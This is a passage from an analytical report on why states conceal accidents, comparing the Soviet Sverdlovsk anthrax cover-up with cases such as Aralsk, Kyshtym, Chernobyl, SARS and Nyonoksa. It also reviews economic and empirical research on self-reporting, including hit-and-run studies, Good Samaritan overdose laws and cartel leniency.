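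None of these domestic motives easily explains why the Soviet Union put so much effort into deceiving foreigners. The KGB could seize records and silence patients without sending anyone abroad. Moscow could have told Washington that a military accident was none of its business, or said nothing. Instead, it defended a false diagnosis for more than a decade. In 1986 Nikiforov showed Meselson autopsy photographs and said that the inner surface of the lungs had been undamaged in every case. The Soviet public did not need to hear this medical argument, which was meant to persuade foreign scientists that the victims had eaten the spores.

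The treaty helps explain why the Soviet government told the meat story abroad, because it made the accident an international question. Without it, the United States would have had little ground for demanding an explanation, and Moscow would have had less need to offer one. The rival motives can explain why Moscow kept to the story once Washington had asked. The government had already told it at home, and foreign radio reached Soviet listeners, so a different account abroad would have discredited both. Prestige would also have given Moscow a reason to answer a public accusation, whatever the law said.

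### Which motive best explains each act

Military secrecy best explains why the weapons program was hidden, since that policy was much older than the treaty. It also best explains how the accident was first hidden, since the military withheld the truth even from doctors on the emergency commission, and the Soviet state hid accidents in lawful programs too. Fear of domestic blame probably strengthened this silence at Compound 19, but it is harder to show that this fear governed decisions in Moscow after the minister's visit.

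The Soviet government had different reasons for telling the cover story at home and abroad. At home, officials had to explain dozens of deaths, and blaming meat, a familiar source of anthrax, shifted responsibility from the army to butchers and inspectors. Military secrecy and the wish to avoid blame at home are enough to explain why they told the public this story. The treaty best explains why the government kept elaborating it for foreign scientists and diplomats, though prestige and the need for consistency also contributed.

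Ordinary secrecy does not easily explain why Soviet officials refused an investigation. Sverdlovsk was a closed city, but officials made exceptions, as Ellis's visits show. Meselson's team later traced the source without interviewing anyone inside Compound 19. Soviet officials could have allowed that kind of inquiry in the 1980s and still kept foreigners out of the laboratory. By refusing it, they protected the false account of how people had died. The treaty gave them a strong reason to do so, and they also had their earlier lies to conceal.

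## Accidents hidden in lawful programs

The Soviet army could lawfully develop smallpox as a weapon in 1971, when the disease broke out in Aralsk, a city of about 50,000 people on the northern shore of the Aral Sea. If an army weapons test caused the outbreak, the Soviet germ weapons program had two accidents in eight years that killed civilians, one before the BWC existed and one after it took effect. Moscow hid both. Aralsk is therefore the closest known case to a counterfactual test of what the Soviet state would have done about Sverdlovsk if the program had been lawful.

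### The smallpox outbreak at Aralsk

Most of what outsiders know about the Aralsk epidemic comes from a secret Soviet medical report that Bakyt Atshabar, the director of a Kazakh disease institute, gave to an American research center in late 2001. *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002) contains a translation of the report and an analysis by Alan Zelicoff, a physician at Sandia National Laboratories who had interviewed two of the survivors by telephone.

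The first patient was a 24-year-old fisheries researcher who had spent several weeks on the Aral Sea aboard the *Lev Berg*. She returned to Aralsk around 11 August and soon developed a fever and a rash. Her nine-year-old brother fell ill on 27 August, and a pediatrician diagnosed hives. The Soviet Union had not had a case of smallpox for ten years, and nobody recognized the disease until 21 September, when a hospital doctor suspected it in a young teacher who had visited the family. Ten people caught it. The teacher and two infants, all unvaccinated, died.

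Once doctors had the diagnosis, the response was fast and very large. Police quarantined the city on 24 September. By 1 October, 143 medical workers had arrived from other places, including Moscow and Leningrad. They and their local colleagues vaccinated nearly 50,000 people in less than two weeks, isolated hundreds more at a makeshift site on the edge of town, and disinfected 18 tons of household goods.

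Doctors in Aralsk therefore knew they were fighting smallpox, but the rest of the world did not. The Soviet government never reported the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO), although an international agreement required it to. American intelligence seems not to have noticed the outbreak. The law favored disclosure in this case, because it required the government to report smallpox but did not forbid it to test a smallpox weapon.

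The secret lasted even among specialists. The Soviet report's staff list includes an I. D. Ladnyy among the health ministry representatives sent to Aralsk. An I. D. Ladnyi, almost certainly the same man, later co-wrote the WHO's 1988 history of smallpox eradication. In an expert commentary published with Tucker and Zilinskas's collection, the infectious disease researcher Jack Woodall cites that history as showing that the Soviet Union reported imported cases in 1959 and 1961 and none afterwards.

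### Whether a weapons test caused it

The army tested biological weapons in the open air on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. Zelicoff worked out that the *Lev Berg* was probably south of the island around 30 July, and the wind there usually blew from the north. Smallpox symptoms appear about 13 days after infection, so an infection on 30 July would fit the researcher's memory of falling ill on 11 or 12 August, just after she got home, and her brother's illness about two weeks later.

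The Soviet report gives a different account. It dates her first symptoms to 6 August and suggests that she caught the disease ashore at one of three ports where the ship had stopped. It lists a towel, some fabric and a dress that she bought at the last of them, but she told Zelicoff that she had never left the ship, because only the men could go ashore. The report also considers trade with Afghanistan and goods in the Aralsk market as possible sources, but not the island, although local people knew that the army tested weapons there. Whoever wrote the report may not have known about any smallpox test, or may have thought it unwise to mention one.

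The other main witness is Pyotr Burgasov, who later promoted the tainted-meat story in Sverdlovsk. In November 2001 he told a Moscow newspaper that the army had exploded 400 grams of a smallpox preparation on the island. He said the ship was supposed to stay 40 km away but had come within 15 km. He also said he had telephoned KGB chief Yuri Andropov and told him which weapon was involved, and that Andropov "ordered that not another word be said about it". If this is true, Andropov was hiding a military test that broke no treaty.

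Burgasov is a poor witness. He had lied to foreigners about Sverdlovsk for years, and he wrongly said that everyone the researcher infected had died. Serguei Popov, who worked at Biopreparat facilities for more than 16 years, supports his account. Popov wrote in his commentary that the program had tested a smallpox weapon on the island in the early 1970s. But Biopreparat did not yet exist in 1971, so Popov must have heard about such tests from others.

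Woodall thought the evidence was too thin to choose between a weapons test and an infection from one of the ports. Afghanistan had 1,030 recorded cases of smallpox in 1970, and by that October the disease had spread to northeastern Iran, near the Soviet border. He also doubted that the virus could have survived the journey from the island, because the WHO's experts had estimated in 1970 that airborne viruses would stay dangerous for no more than about 1 km. *Evidence of Long-Distance Aerial Convection of Variola Virus*, a later review of 17 outbreaks, lists Aralsk as the longest case of airborne spread, at 15 km. Most of the other distances it gives are between 0.8 and 1.6 km. But many of those outbreaks involved virus drifting from smallpox hospitals, and exploding 400 grams of a weapon designed to spread through the air could have carried the virus much farther.

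D. A. Henderson, who had led the WHO's eradication campaign, told the Associated Press in June 2002 that the outbreak could have come naturally from Afghanistan. He was less skeptical about the link to weapons in his written commentary, where he called the outbreak further documentation of Soviet work on smallpox. There he mainly disputed Zelicoff's suggestion that the strain was unusually dangerous or resistant to vaccine.

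A weapons test is the more likely cause if the researcher correctly remembered staying aboard, but she was recalling events from 31 years earlier. No Soviet record of the test has been found.

### What Aralsk shows about Sverdlovsk

The doubt about the cause matters less for concealment than for the history of smallpox, because on either explanation the Soviet government concealed an outbreak without having a treaty breach to hide. If the infection came from Afghanistan, the government hid a natural outbreak, which Woodall pointed out it did routinely. Zelicoff had taken the failure to notify the WHO as a sign of a sinister source, and Woodall replied that by this reasoning every unreported cholera outbreak would be suspicious too. Tucker and Zilinskas agree that Soviet epidemics often went unreported because they spoiled the image of a workers' paradise.

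If a weapons test was the cause, the comparison with Sverdlovsk is unusually close. Both accidents came from the same program, while Leonid Brezhnev led the country, Andropov ran the KGB and Burgasov was a senior health official. This makes it hard to argue that Moscow would have been open about Sverdlovsk if the BWC had not existed.

The treaty still had some influence on Aralsk, though. On 5 August 1971, while the *Lev Berg* was still at sea, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the BWC in Geneva. News of a smallpox weapon that autumn would have embarrassed Soviet diplomats, even without revealing a violation. After March 1975, an honest account of Aralsk would also have contradicted the Soviet declaration that the country had no biological weapons. The silence about Aralsk lasted thirty years, but only the first three and a half clearly count as concealment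 in a lawful program.

Moscow also didn't need a cover story for Aralsk, because no foreign government asked about the outbreak. The case is good evidence that the Soviet state would have kept quiet about a lawful weapons accident, but it doesn't show how hard it would have lied if challenged.

Burgasov's later behavior suggests that illegality does give people a reason to hide accidents. The Los Angeles Times (2002) noted that he still insisted the Sverdlovsk victims had eaten infected meat, even after he had talked freely about Aralsk. Only the Sverdlovsk accident involved a breach of a weapons treaty, but telling the truth about it would also have exposed his own lies.

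### Cover stories for a waste tank and a missile

Two earlier Soviet accidents show that the state also told cover stories about lawful programs. On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a secret plutonium plant about 100 km south of Sverdlovsk. No treaty limited Soviet plutonium production. The accident is named after the nearby town of Kyshtym because Mayak and its closed city did not appear on public maps.

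The explosion contaminated a strip of land stretching about 300 km northeast. The authorities eventually moved more than 10,000 people out of it, generally without telling them why. A regional newspaper explained the glow in the sky as northern lights.

In 1976 Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in London, mentioned the disaster in the magazine *New Scientist*. He assumed that Western experts already knew about it, but the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story as rubbish. The CIA had collected reports of the accident for years and released some of them in 1977 after a Freedom of Information Act request. The Soviet government confirmed the explosion only in June 1989, almost 32 years after it happened.

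On 24 October 1960 an R-16 missile caught fire and exploded at the Baikonur launch site in Kazakhstan while crews were still working on it. The explosion and fire killed dozens of people, perhaps more than a hundred. One was Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet Union's nuclear missile forces. The government announced that he had died in a plane crash. An Italian news agency reported a rocket explosion that December, but the first account for Soviet readers appeared in April 1989, in the magazine *Ogonyok*.

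Building missiles was as lawful as making plutonium. An honest announcement would have revealed trouble with a new weapon while Nikita Khrushchev was boasting about Soviet rockets, so either military secrecy or prestige is enough to explain the lie. Fear of punishment is a weaker explanation, because Leonid Brezhnev, who led the inquiry, reportedly decided to punish nobody on the grounds that the guilty were already dead. When the Sverdlovsk accident happened in 1979, Brezhnev was leading the country and had already helped to manage the aftermath of a military disaster that the state blamed on something else.

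### Accidents that others could detect

The Chernobyl reactor that exploded on 26 April 1986 belonged to a civilian power station, and running it broke no treaty. Officials evacuated the nearby city of Pripyat on the afternoon of 27 April but told the rest of the country nothing. On the morning of 28 April, a worker set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 km away. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation and at first got none. That evening, Soviet television broadcast a short statement that an accident had damaged a reactor.

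The Soviet government admitted the Chernobyl accident within three days, but not its full cause. At a meeting in Vienna in August, its experts surprised foreign colleagues with a detailed report that put most of the blame on the plant's operators. The report played down a flaw in the control rods, which could briefly increase the reactor's power when operators inserted them to shut it down. A Soviet review in 1991 put much more of the blame on the design. No treaty required Moscow to notify its neighbors at the time of the accident, though one existed by the end of 1986.

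A smaller accident in 2019 followed a similar course. On 8 August an explosion at a navy test range near the village of Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five people. The defense ministry described it as a fire in a liquid-fueled rocket engine and said that nothing harmful had escaped. But the nearby city of Severodvinsk had posted a notice on its website reporting a brief rise in radiation, which it soon removed. Two days after the explosion, the state nuclear company Rosatom said that five of its employees had died while working on an engine with a radioactive power source.

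American officials later said the explosion was caused by a nuclear reaction while the Russians were recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the sea. Russia did not confirm this account. No treaty banned such a missile. In the days after the accident, several Russian stations in the international monitoring network for nuclear tests stopped sending data. Russia said sharing the data was voluntary because the test ban treaty had not entered into force.

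Hospital staff in the regional capital, Arkhangelsk, told reporters that they had treated some of the injured without being warned that the patients were radioactive. Doctors in Sverdlovsk had similarly been left uninformed forty years earlier. The repetition strongly supports the secrecy motive, because the Russian military had no banned weapon to hide at Nyonoksa.

### Sheep in Utah and pneumonia in Guangdong

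Armies and health ministries in other countries have behaved in similar ways, though Soviet and Russian habits could explain all of the cases above. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army test site in Utah. Zenova opened her 1990 article on Sverdlovsk with the incident, putting the number of dead sheep at 6,400 and noting that American officers had also denied any involvement.

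The Army had sprayed the nerve agent VX from a jet on 13 March, the day before the sheep began to sicken. The United States could lawfully make and test nerve agents at the time. Army spokesmen denied that any test could be responsible, but about a week later the office of Frank Moss, a senator from Utah, released an Army document that described the spraying. The Army paid the ranchers without accepting blame. Its own researchers found VX in snow and grass from the area in a study finished in 1970, but the public learned of the study only in 1998.

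The first known patient with SARS, a new and often fatal kind of pneumonia, fell ill in the Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. SARS was a natural disease, so China had no program to protect. It also had no treaty duty to report the outbreak, because the international health rules then in force covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. But Chinese secrecy rules treated information about epidemics as a state secret until the health ministry announced it.

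China told the WHO about the SARS outbreak in February 2003, after rumors had spread abroad, and said that it was under control. In April a retired army surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, wrote to the press that military hospitals in Beijing had far more patients than the government admitted. On 20 April the government raised its case count for Beijing from 37 to 339 and removed the health minister and the city's mayor. SARS fits the argument Guillemin had made the year before, that secrecy of any kind, not only military secrecy, can delay diagnosis in a deadly epidemic.

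### The cases side by side

| Case | Legal status | What officials hid, and from whom | How long | What ended the silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym, 1957 | Lawful plutonium production | The explosion and fallout, from residents and other countries | Almost 32 years | An exile's account, then Gorbachev's policy of openness |
| Nedelin disaster, 1960 | Lawful missile program | The explosion and the deaths, from the public and other countries | 28 years | Freer Soviet press |
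| Dugway, 1968 | Lawful nerve agent test | The test, from ranchers and the public; later the evidence of its role | About a week; 28 years for the 1970 study | A senator's office, later a newspaper |
| Aralsk, 1971 | Lawful weapons test, if that was the cause; failure to report broke health rules | The outbreak, from the WHO and other countries; the likely source, probably from doctors too | 30 years | A retired official and a Kazakh scientist |
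| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Illegal weapons production | The leak, from doctors, residents and other countries | 13 years | Collapse of the Soviet Union and Yeltsin's admission |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Lawful power station | The accident, from the public and neighboring countries; later the design flaws | Under 3 days; 5 years for the flaws | Radiation readings in Sweden; a Soviet review |
| SARS, 2002–2003 | Natural outbreak, no treaty duty to report | The outbreak, then its size, from the public and the WHO | About 3 months; 5 months for its size | Rumors abroad; an army surgeon's letter |
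| Nyonoksa, 2019 | Lawful weapon development | The radioactive source, from doctors and the public; the type of weapon | 2 days for the source; no Russian confirmation of the weapon | Radiation readings and Rosatom's statement |

Officials hid something in all eight cases, but only Sverdlovsk involved a banned weapons program. States evidently hide accidents even when they have no treaty breach to conceal. But the table can't show how often they do this, because most of these cases are well known partly for their cover-ups.

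### Whether illegality made concealment last longer

Moscow hid Kyshtym and the death of Nedelin for longer than the accident in its illegal program at Sverdlovsk, mainly because they happened earlier. It took about three decades to admit them and 13 years to admit Sverdlovsk, but the two older secrets came out within a few months of each other in 1989, when Soviet censorship was weakening. The longer delays therefore don't count against the treaty motive.

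Of the comparisons between these cases, the timing of disclosure gives the most support to the idea that illegality prolonged the concealment. In December 1989, about six months after confirming the Kyshtym explosion, Soviet officials discussed what to say about Sverdlovsk and decided to keep blaming natural causes. Gorbachev's government had just allowed two old military secrets to come out, but it kept hiding the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, which would have exposed a treaty violation.

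The contrast with Sverdlovsk still only moderately supports the illegality motive, because legality was not the only difference. Kyshtym and the Nedelin disaster were about thirty years old by then, and few of those responsible still held power. The Americans had long known about Soviet plutonium and missiles, while the germ weapons program was still running in secret. A lawful program that was equally secret and active might have stayed hidden too. Soviet officials also had to protect their story that tainted meat had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths, and they had no comparable record of lies about Kyshtym.

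The time between the first published report abroad and the official admission measures a government's stubbornness better than the total length of its silence. That time was about twelve and a half years for both Kyshtym (November 1976 to June 1989) and Sverdlovsk (October 1979 to May 1992). By this measure, Moscow resisted admitting an accident in a lawful program for about as long as one in an illegal program.

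Moscow put much more effort into lying about Sverdlovsk, though. Western governments did not press it about Kyshtym, and silence was usually enough, but the treaty gave Washington grounds to keep asking about Sverdlovsk. Illegality therefore explains how much effort Moscow put into the concealment better than it explains how long the concealment lasted.

Whether neighbors could detect a Soviet accident seems to have mattered more to Moscow's openness than whether the activity was legal. Soviet officials admitted the Chernobyl accident quickly, but fallout over Sweden left them little choice. That same summer, Gorbachev's officials were still telling Meselson the meat story about Sverdlovsk, where no foreign instrument could have picked up the spores. Kyshtym was a lawful nuclear accident like Chernobyl, but its fallout landed mainly inside the Soviet Union, and Moscow hid it for decades.

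The political system also affected how long an accident stayed hidden. Eleven days after the Kyshtym explosion, a fire broke out in a reactor at Windscale, a British plutonium plant. The public heard about it within days, and the authorities banned the sale of milk from nearby farms, but Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the full report, which came out only in 1988. At Windscale and Dugway, a freer press and elected politicians meant that the public learned of the accidents sooner, but officials kept the most damaging findings secret for about as long as Moscow hid Kyshtym.

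All of these comparisons depend on accidents that eventually became known. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, a survey of laboratory and weapons accidents, describes Sverdlovsk as the only well-documented accident in a state germ weapons program since the BWC took effect, and says there were almost certainly several others. If illegality makes states hide accidents more successfully, the clearest cases would be missing from the record, as would any accidents that lawful programs successfully hid. Aralsk stayed out of the record for thirty years, and might still be unknown if Burgasov had not given an interview and Atshabar had not handed over a report.

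## Whether prohibition makes people and organizations hide accidents

A handful of famous accidents cannot show how much illegality adds to concealment, because no two of them differ only in their legal status. But there are thousands of car crashes and drug overdoses, and legislatures have changed the laws around them on known dates, so researchers can compare what people did before and after. Economists have also worked out when people who cause harm can be expected to report it.

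### The price of reporting and the price of silence

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) gives the standard model of self-reporting. In the model, someone has already done harm. If he stays silent, the authorities catch him with probability p and impose a penalty s, so his expected penalty is ps. He reports if the certain penalty for reporting, r, is no greater than ps.

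Suppose the fine for a chemical spill is $10,000 and inspectors trace one spill in five. A firm that stays silent then pays $2,000 on average, while one that reports pays the full fine, so firms stay silent. If the authorities cut the fine to $2,000 for firms that report, reporting costs no more than silence. The lower fine doesn't make spills more attractive, because firms already expected to pay only $2,000 for each one.

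Kaplow and Shavell identify two advantages of such a scheme. Inspectors don't have to search for firms that come forward, and those firms pay a definite penalty instead of risking a larger one. The economist Robert Innes later added that a firm that reports can clean up before the damage spreads. Early cleanup would be especially valuable if a germ escaped.

Prohibition matters in this model when reporting an accident reveals a second offense. Suppose the firm had no license to store the chemical, the fine for that is $50,000, and anyone who learns of the spill also discovers the missing license. The table uses only invented figures to show what each firm would do.

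| Firm and discount | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed, no discount | $10,000 | $2,000 | Silence |
| Licensed, discount on the spill | $2,000 | $2,000 | Report |
| Unlicensed, discount on the spill only | $52,000 | $12,000 | Silence |
| Unlicensed, discount on both offenses | $12,000 | $12,000 | Report |

Discounting only the penalty for the spill will not make the unlicensed firm report it. The authorities must also forgive $40,000 of the $50,000 license fine. This does not weaken the license rule, since a firm that hid its spill already expected to lose only $12,000. Forgiving the whole fine would weaken it, because a firm could then report a trivial spill to get its unlicensed storage pardoned.

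The earlier model of a state's choice works the same way but also includes the consequences of being caught in a lie and the harm silence does to the response. Both models assume that the party knows roughly how likely discovery is and trusts any promised discount.

### Why a firm might avoid finding out

A firm can report only what it knows about. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, argued that strict corporate liability can give firms a reason not to look for crimes by their employees. Under strict liability, a firm pays for these crimes even if it did everything reasonable to prevent them. Monitoring employees saves the firm money by deterring some crimes, but it also produces records and witnesses that help prosecutors prove the rest, for which the firm must then pay.

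For example, suppose that a firm's employees commit ten offenses a year, and that the government catches 10 percent of them and fines the firm $1 million for each one it catches. The firm expects to pay $1 million a year. If internal audits would cut the offenses to eight but raise the chance of detection to 25 percent, the firm would expect to pay $2 million, so it is better off without the audits. Doubling the fine would double the extra amount it expects to pay because of the audits, from $1 million to $2 million. If the audits would cut the offenses to three, however, the firm would expect to pay $750,000 at the original fine, and the audits might be worthwhile. Strict liability therefore discourages monitoring only when the higher chance of detection raises expected fines by more than the drop in offenses lowers them.

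One remedy is to reduce the penalty for firms that monitor themselves and report what they find. In a later New York University Law Review article, Arlen and Reinier Kraakman observed that lawmakers, especially in criminal law, were already moving this way by reducing or eliminating liability for firms that act to deter wrongdoing.

Arlen's argument is about incentives and does not measure how many firms avoid looking, but it points to a kind of concealment that is hard to catch. An organization doing forbidden work might leave out the alarms, logs and health checks that would document a leak, so that its managers could deny an accident without lying.

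### Drivers who flee the scene

An unlicensed driver resembles the unlicensed firm in the example, because stopping after a crash may reveal that he should not have been driving. *How Does Granting Driving Privileges to Undocumented Migrants Affect Traffic Fatalities?* (Amuedo-Dorantes and Dziadula, 2023) cites figures showing that 15 percent of unlicensed drivers in fatal crashes in the United States leave the scene, compared with 1.7 percent of licensed drivers. Unlicensed drivers may also be more reckless or more often drunk, so the gap doesn't show that lacking a license makes them flee.

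Better evidence comes from California, which began giving driver's licenses to unauthorized immigrants on 1 January 2015 and issued more than 600,000 in the first year. *Providing driver's licenses to unauthorized immigrants in California improves traffic safety* (Lueders, Hainmueller and Lawrence, 2017) uses monthly police records of accidents from 2006 to 2015 to compare counties where many immigrants got these licenses with counties where few did.

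The rate of hit-and-run accidents fell by 7 to 10 percent, or about 4,000 accidents in 2015, while the overall and fatal accident rates did not noticeably change. The researchers also estimated that at-fault drivers became responsible for more than $17 million in damage that they would otherwise have left to their victims (Duan 2017, *Should States Give Driver's Licenses to Unauthorized Residents?*).

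The new license holders seem to have been driving already. Denning reports in *Study Suggests that Licensing Unauthorized Immigrants Improves Traffic Safety* that they were less likely to register a car than other newly licensed drivers. This makes the study unusually close to the counterfactual test for Sverdlovsk, since the driving went on much as before while its legal status changed.

But besides making driving lawful, the law barred officials from using the special license as a reason to investigate or detain its holder over immigration status. The drivers were still in the country unlawfully, but meeting the police was now less dangerous for them. The researchers thought drivers had stopped fleeing partly because they were less afraid of deportation and partly because they no longer expected to lose their cars. Recovering an impounded car can easily cost more than $1,000, according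 to the Immigration Policy Lab's *Authorized to Drive*. The study therefore can't separate the effect of ending a prohibition from the effect of protecting people who are still breaking another law.

The estimate is also large for such a small group. By 2018, about a million immigrants had these licenses, which the California Department of Insurance put at roughly 4 percent of all licenses in the state. The 600,000 issued in 2015 would be about 2.5 percent. If these drivers had crashed as often as others and fled as often as unlicensed drivers in fatal crashes do, they would have caused about 18 percent of hit-and-runs. To produce the estimated drop, roughly 40 to 55 percent of those who would have fled would have had to stay. That is possible, but it would be a remarkable change in one year, particularly because many drivers did not get their licenses until months into 2015.

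The statistician Andrew Gelman, who reviewed the study for the Associated Press, said there were "too many alternative explanations," according to CBS News.

Later work on California gives him some support. *Driver's Licenses for Unauthorized Immigrants and Auto Insurance* (Churchill, Mackay and Tan, 2020) reports that a 2018 study by the Institute for Social Research found no relationship between the licenses and hit-and-runs. The institute measured a county's exposure to the law by the share of unauthorized immigrants in its population. Lueders and colleagues had instead estimated how many of the new licenses each county issued by comparing the total number of licenses with the earlier trend, because California did not publish the county figures.

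The institute speculated that the licenses had at first made immigrants more willing to deal with the police, but that the 2016 election and the Trump administration's immigration policy had cancelled the effect. If so, the promise of protection worked only while people believed it. Churchill and colleagues did not test hit-and-runs, but when they added data for 2016 and 2017, they found that total collisions had risen in the counties that issued the most licenses. This casts some doubt on the idea that driving had stayed the same.

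Amuedo-Dorantes and Dziadula studied fatal crashes between 1990 and 2019 in six states with many unauthorized immigrants. California, Illinois, Nevada and New Mexico let them get driver's licenses, while Arizona and Texas did not. In the main analysis, licensing reduced the share of fatal crashes that were hit-and-runs by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points, from an average of 6 percent. The overall rate of fatal crashes did not change significantly. The researchers found no effect in states with very few unauthorized immigrants, as one would expect if the licenses caused the decline.

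Their main estimate is less solid than it looks. When they broke down a simpler version of it, the comparison of the four licensing states with Arizona and Texas showed a drop of only 0.1 percentage points. More than 90 percent of the estimated effect came from comparing the four states with one another, since they had adopted the policy at different times. Another statistical method gave a drop of 3.5 points, but it was so uncertain that the true effect could have been zero.

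These studies make it likely that some drivers flee because they fear exposing a second offense, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The studies also don't show that prohibition increases the total number of hidden accidents. Denning reports that North Carolina legislators proposed heavier penalties for unlicensed driving instead of issuing licenses. These would give an unlicensed driver more reason to flee after a crash, but they might also keep some of these drivers off the road. A ban can therefore raise the share of accidents that people hide while reducing the number of accidents.

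### Witnesses who don't call an ambulance

People who witness a drug overdose may hesitate to call for help because the police may come too. Good Samaritan laws protect callers from some drug charges while leaving the drugs illegal. All fifty American states now have some form of these laws, according to *Using qualitative system dynamics modeling to understand overdose bystander behavior*, and Canada passed one in 2017. If fear of prosecution is the main obstacle, the laws should lead to more calls.

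Canada's Good Samaritan law apparently did not make drug users in Vancouver more likely to call an ambulance for an overdose. For *A drug-related Good Samaritan Law and calling emergency medical services*, Moallef, Choi and colleagues (2021) interviewed 540 drug users who had recently witnessed an overdose, leaving out cases where somebody else had called or the victim had recovered unaided. About 53 percent had called an ambulance, and the figure was almost the same before and after the law. After adjusting for differences between the two groups, the researchers estimated that the odds of calling were 19 percent lower under the law, with a margin of error from 48 percent lower to 25 percent higher. They had no data for the two years around the law's passage and could have missed a short-lived rise or a small lasting one.

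*Trends and characteristics during 17 years of naloxone distribution and administration* draws on reports from people whom a Pittsburgh program had supplied with naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. Calls to emergency services rose briefly after a Good Samaritan law took effect there in January 2015, but by the second half of 2017, people called for help in fewer than 6 percent of overdoses. Fear of arrest persisted, but some people may have thought that a victim who had revived needed no ambulance.

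The evidence on deaths is also mixed. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions to the Overdose Epidemic* (2021) cites several studies that found no significant effect of these laws on fatal overdoses.

Limited protection may be one reason for these disappointing results. The Canadian law covers possession for personal use but not drug dealing, and a quarter of the witnesses in Vancouver were involved in dealing. In Ohio, according to *It's a last straw situation* (2026), a person can use the immunity only twice, and people on parole or probation cannot use it at all. Witnesses may also fear losing their housing or custody of their children, which immunity from prosecution does not prevent. In Vancouver, the odds of calling were about half as high for people living in single-room hotels as for people in ordinary housing. Fear of eviction might explain this difference,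 though the study did not test that explanation.

Some people don't know about the protection. In an Indiana survey, *Lay responder naloxone access and Good Samaritan law compliance*, those who knew about it were more likely to have called for help, but the result was based on 75 people and barely reached statistical significance. People who are more willing to call may also be more likely to learn about the law. In British Columbia, nearly 90 percent of people taught about the Canadian law said they would call at a future overdose, according to *Intention to seek emergency medical services during community overdose events*. Witnesses in Vancouver actually called at a lower rate, which is a reason to discount such stated intentions.

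The overdose studies show that a promise not to prosecute may change little if it covers only some of what people fear, or if they do not trust it. Drug use remained illegal throughout, so the studies do not show that illegality is unimportant. The California license gave drivers more tangible protection, since they had it in their wallets before any accident.

### Cartel members who confess

Leniency has had better results against cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree on prices. In 1993 the US Justice Department began to guarantee immunity to the first member to confess before an investigation had started. Nathan Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) examines two decades of federal cartel cases. The number of cartels the government discovered rose soon after the change and then fell below its earlier level, as one would expect if leniency first exposed existing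 cartels and then discouraged new ones. The paper estimates that leniency raised the rate of detection by 62 percent and cut the rate at which cartels formed by 59 percent.

Nobody can count the cartels that were never discovered, so these estimates depend on Miller's model of how cartels form and collapse. Another change in enforcement around the same time could have produced a similar pattern.

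The mechanism also depends on partners in the offense. Each member of a cartel knows that another may confess first and take the only guaranteed immunity, which makes silence riskier for all of them. A state that hides its own accident usually has no such partner, though its scientists may defect. Pasechnik's defection made silence riskier for Moscow, but no one had promised Moscow immunity if it confessed.

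### Penalties without a court

Kaplow and Shavell assume an authority that sets one penalty for violators who report themselves and another for those who are caught, and that keeps its promises. No such authority exists for great powers, so the consequences of admitting a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention depended on how other governments chose to react.

Weak penalties do not by themselves make a state more likely to report. If both fines in the chemical example fell by 90 percent, the unlicensed firm would still stay silent, because it would pay $5,200 for reporting and expect to lose $1,200 by staying silent. Weak penalties do make the ban less important relative to other reasons for secrecy or openness, such as protecting military information or getting medical help. A state's power to block investigators does favor silence, because it lowers the chance of discovery and therefore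 the expected penalty for not reporting.

A credible discount is also much harder to offer to a state than to a firm. In 1979 President Carter could have promised to respond mildly to a Soviet confession, but he could not have promised that senators would ignore it when they voted on SALT II. He also could not have controlled how other governments and newspapers responded. The overdose studies suggest that such partial promises may have little effect.

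### Violations that rivals know about

A government that catches another state breaking a treaty may say nothing, so the violator may go unpunished. The government may want to expose the violation, but publishing the evidence could reveal the satellite, intercepted call or informant that supplied it, and the violator could then block that source. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this a disclosure dilemma in their book *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020).

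Carnegie and Carson argue that an international organization can help if it can use intelligence without making it public. Their 2019 article, *The Disclosure Dilemma*, examines the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. After the agency became better at protecting secrets, governments shared more intelligence with it, and the number of suspected nuclear weapons facilities fell. But the end of the Cold War and the 1991 discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program also changed many things around that time, so better protection of secrets may not be the only cause.

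The disclosure dilemma makes it less risky for a state to hide an accident, because even rivals who learn the truth may not publish it. Britain and the United States pressed Gorbachev in private, perhaps partly to protect what they knew. Carnegie and Carson's evidence is about governments that inform on others, so it does not show that a confidential channel would persuade a state to report itself.

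### Openness as a military risk

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that even a state with no violation to hide may have reason to refuse monitoring. An arms control agreement needs enough monitoring to show that each side is complying, but the same monitoring can reveal where a state's forces are and how to attack them. If enough monitoring to reassure one side would endanger the other, the two cannot reach an agreement, even if both would prefer to spend less on weapons.

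One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when it had to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and admit inspectors. They argue that Iraq resisted the inspectors partly because what the inspectors learned could help the United States attack the regime. On this view, a state may obstruct inspectors even when it has few banned weapons left to hide.

An honest accident report creates a similar risk, since it can reveal where a laboratory is, what it makes and what can go wrong there. Reducing the penalties doesn't remove this risk, because the harm comes from the information itself. In the California case, by contrast, a licensed driver who stayed at the scene had much less to fear from telling the police who he was. Coe and Vaynman's argument also suggests that bans on closely guarded military work will often have weak monitoring, as the BWC did. The chance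 of discovery will then be low, so states will have less reason to report the accidents that other governments most want to hear about.

### Agencies with different interests

People in a firm or government may gain or lose separately from the organization. Angelucci and Han, who study corporate crime, note that programs offering leniency to a firm that reports often shield its employees too, but programs for employees who report on their own are rare. A treaty that promised leniency to a state would not protect the laboratory director whose staff left out a filter. He would still have reason to hide the accident from his own government, and the government could not report an accident it did not know about.

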